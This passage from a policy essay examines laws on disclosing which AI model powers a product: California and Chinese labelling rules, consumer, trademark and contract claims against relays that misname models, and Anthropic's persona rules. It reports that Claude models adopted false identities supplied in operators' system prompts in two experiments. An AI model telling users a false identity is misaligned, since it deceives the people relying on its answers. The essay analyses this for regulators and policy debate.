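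SB 1000 also dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label. Users lost little information about the model, because the earlier text, reproduced in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, only required the visible label to identify content as AI-generated. The provider and version appeared only in the hidden label.

A user can read a hidden label by uploading the file to a free detection tool, which each provider must offer or arrange through a third party. A provider's tool only has to recognize content from its own system, so someone with an image of unknown origin may have to try several tools. The EU code tries to solve this by having its signatories make their detection tools work together by February 2, 2027.

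The California act also requires a provider that licenses its system to another company to notify that company of its duties under the act. If the provider knows that the licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the license or send a warning. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. An image generator sold under another company's brand should therefore keep labeling its images, and the label could reveal a supplier hidden by the brand name.

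State officials can seek $5,000 per violation of California's AI disclosure act, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), which describes the act as it stood in August. Users cannot sue under the act. From January 2027, large online platforms will also have to check content for provenance labels and show users what they find. That should help people who would never upload a file to a checking tool.

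An older and narrower California law covers text. Since 2019, it has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It does not require companies to disclose which model the bot uses.

### China

China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025, and cover text, images, audio and video. They require a visible label on several kinds of AI-generated content that could confuse the public, and a hidden label in the metadata of files. The hidden label identifies the content as AI-generated and includes the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The service provider may not be the company that trained the model.

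An earlier Chinese rule comes closer to requiring companies to tell users which model they are using. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public generally have to register it with the authorities. In April 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told companies whose apps are built on registered models to display the model's name and registration number prominently or on a product details page.

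A notice like this is still reliable only if the operator is honest. If Moonshot passed off some of Claude's answers as Kimi's, as Anthropic alleges, an app could have displayed Kimi's correct registration number beside answers from Claude.

| Rule | That it is an AI | Who provides it | Which model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, chatbots | Yes, unless obvious | No, but agents should say whom they act for | No |
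| EU, marks on content | Yes, machine-readable | Optional | Optional |
| EU, model developers | Not covered | Told to companies that build on the model | Described to those companies, not to users |
| California, images, video and audio | Yes, hidden | Yes, hidden | System name and version, hidden |
| China, labels on content | Yes, visible or hidden | Name or code, in metadata | No |
| China, apps built on registered models | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, in the app or its product details |

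### When a false name breaks the law

A company can break the law by naming the wrong model, even if it doesn't have to name one at all. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the commission's 1983 policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and to affect their decisions. The company does not have to intend the deception.

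A relay that advertises Claude Opus 5 but runs a cheaper model easily meets this test, since customers choose and pay for a model by name. It is less clear whether a shop's chatbot that wrongly says "I am Claude" does. The name probably wouldn't matter to someone asking about a refund, but it might affect whether someone shares a confidential document. The survey by Li and colleagues is some evidence that a wrong name would affect customers' decisions.

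According to the European Commission's guidelines, EU consumer law similarly bans misleading claims and omissions about a product's main characteristics, and a trader may have to disclose before a sale that a product is AI-driven. The argument that the particular model is a main characteristic is strongest for a subscription sold under the model's name. These rules protect consumers, but many relay customers are businesses.

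The Lanham Act, the US trademark statute, also prohibits a false designation of origin, that is, of where a product comes from. Anthropic could sue under this provision if a relay sold another model as Claude, but the relay's customers could not. The Supreme Court held in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that only those with a commercial interest in their reputation or sales can sue under this part of the act.

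The same provision can also cover the reverse, when a company sells someone else's product as its own. But *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) limits such claims. In that case, a company had edited an old television series and sold it under its own name. The Supreme Court read "origin" to mean the producer of the physical goods, not the author of the ideas in them. This reading makes it harder for a developer to argue that a rival is concealing the true origin of a distilled model. A hosted model isn't a physical product, so it is uncertain how a court would apply the rule to one.

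Customers of a dishonest relay have a simpler claim for breach of contract. For example, if a laboratory paid $1,000 for answers from Claude Opus 5 but received answers from a model that would have cost $100, it could ordinarily claim the $900 difference. If it also had to withdraw a paper, its loss would be much larger, but the relay's terms may exclude liability for the additional loss.

Proving the breach is harder, because the relay's owner could blame a failed audit on the relay's settings unless the contract lists the permitted ones. The laboratory would also have to find the owner, who may be in another country, and decide whether $900 is worth a lawsuit.

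### What developers allow under another brand

Developers also have rules for models that appear under another company's name. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 and uses in training, an operator may give Claude a new name and personality and ask it not to reveal which model the product uses. Claude may then decline to name the model, but it should not deny being Claude or imply that the product runs on another model. It should also never deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks.

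Under these rules, a shop's assistant called Alder could answer "I can't discuss which model I use" but not "I am not Claude".

An operator can get around the rule with one sentence in the system prompt, since Claude models accepted false identities supplied there in both Świstak's test and the identity-swap experiment. The models may have treated the operator's statement as true, in which case they weren't disobeying the rule. An honesty rule only helps users if the model has the right information, so developers would also have to forbid operators from supplying a false name.

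### Should companies have to name the model?

The case for a legal duty to name the model is clearest in procurement, where buyers may have to avoid certain suppliers. Large buyers can demand the model's name in a contract, but a small school choosing a homework app has much less bargaining power.

Safety is another reason to disclose which model version a product uses. If researchers found that one version gave dangerous advice about a medicine, people could avoid it only if they knew which products used it. Someone who had already followed the advice could complain to the operator without knowing the version, but they would need it to show whether the fault lay in the model or in the operator's instructions.

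Companies object that a supplier's identity can be a trade secret, and EU law gives some weight to this concern. But an operator could still give the name to a regulator in confidence, much as model developers must give technical documentation to EU authorities on request. China's rule for registered models goes further, requiring apps to publish the name.

Models also change often, so a printed notice would soon be out of date. This is a good argument against naming the model in terms and conditions that a company updates once a year, but a weaker one against a label that software writes for each answer. California already calls for a version in every labeled image, and Anthropic's apps can show which model answered when an Opus model replaces Fable.

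There is better evidence for the objection that people will ignore the label. When Meta (2026) announced that it would sign the EU code, it warned that a "growing array of different labels and disclosures" could overwhelm people. Meta has an interest in lighter rules, but the European Commission also warns about "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing messages they see too often. The research on browser padlocks also supports the objection.

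That evidence weakens the case for another on-screen banner, but not the case for information that people can look up when they need it. A reasonable rule would require the name of the responsible company where every user sees it, and the model and version on a details page or in a record attached to each answer. Operators would have to keep those records long enough for someone harmed by an answer to obtain them. Regulators would also need the power to compare the records with the operator's server logs and its bills from the model's supplier, because a company that swaps models to save money could easily enter a false name.
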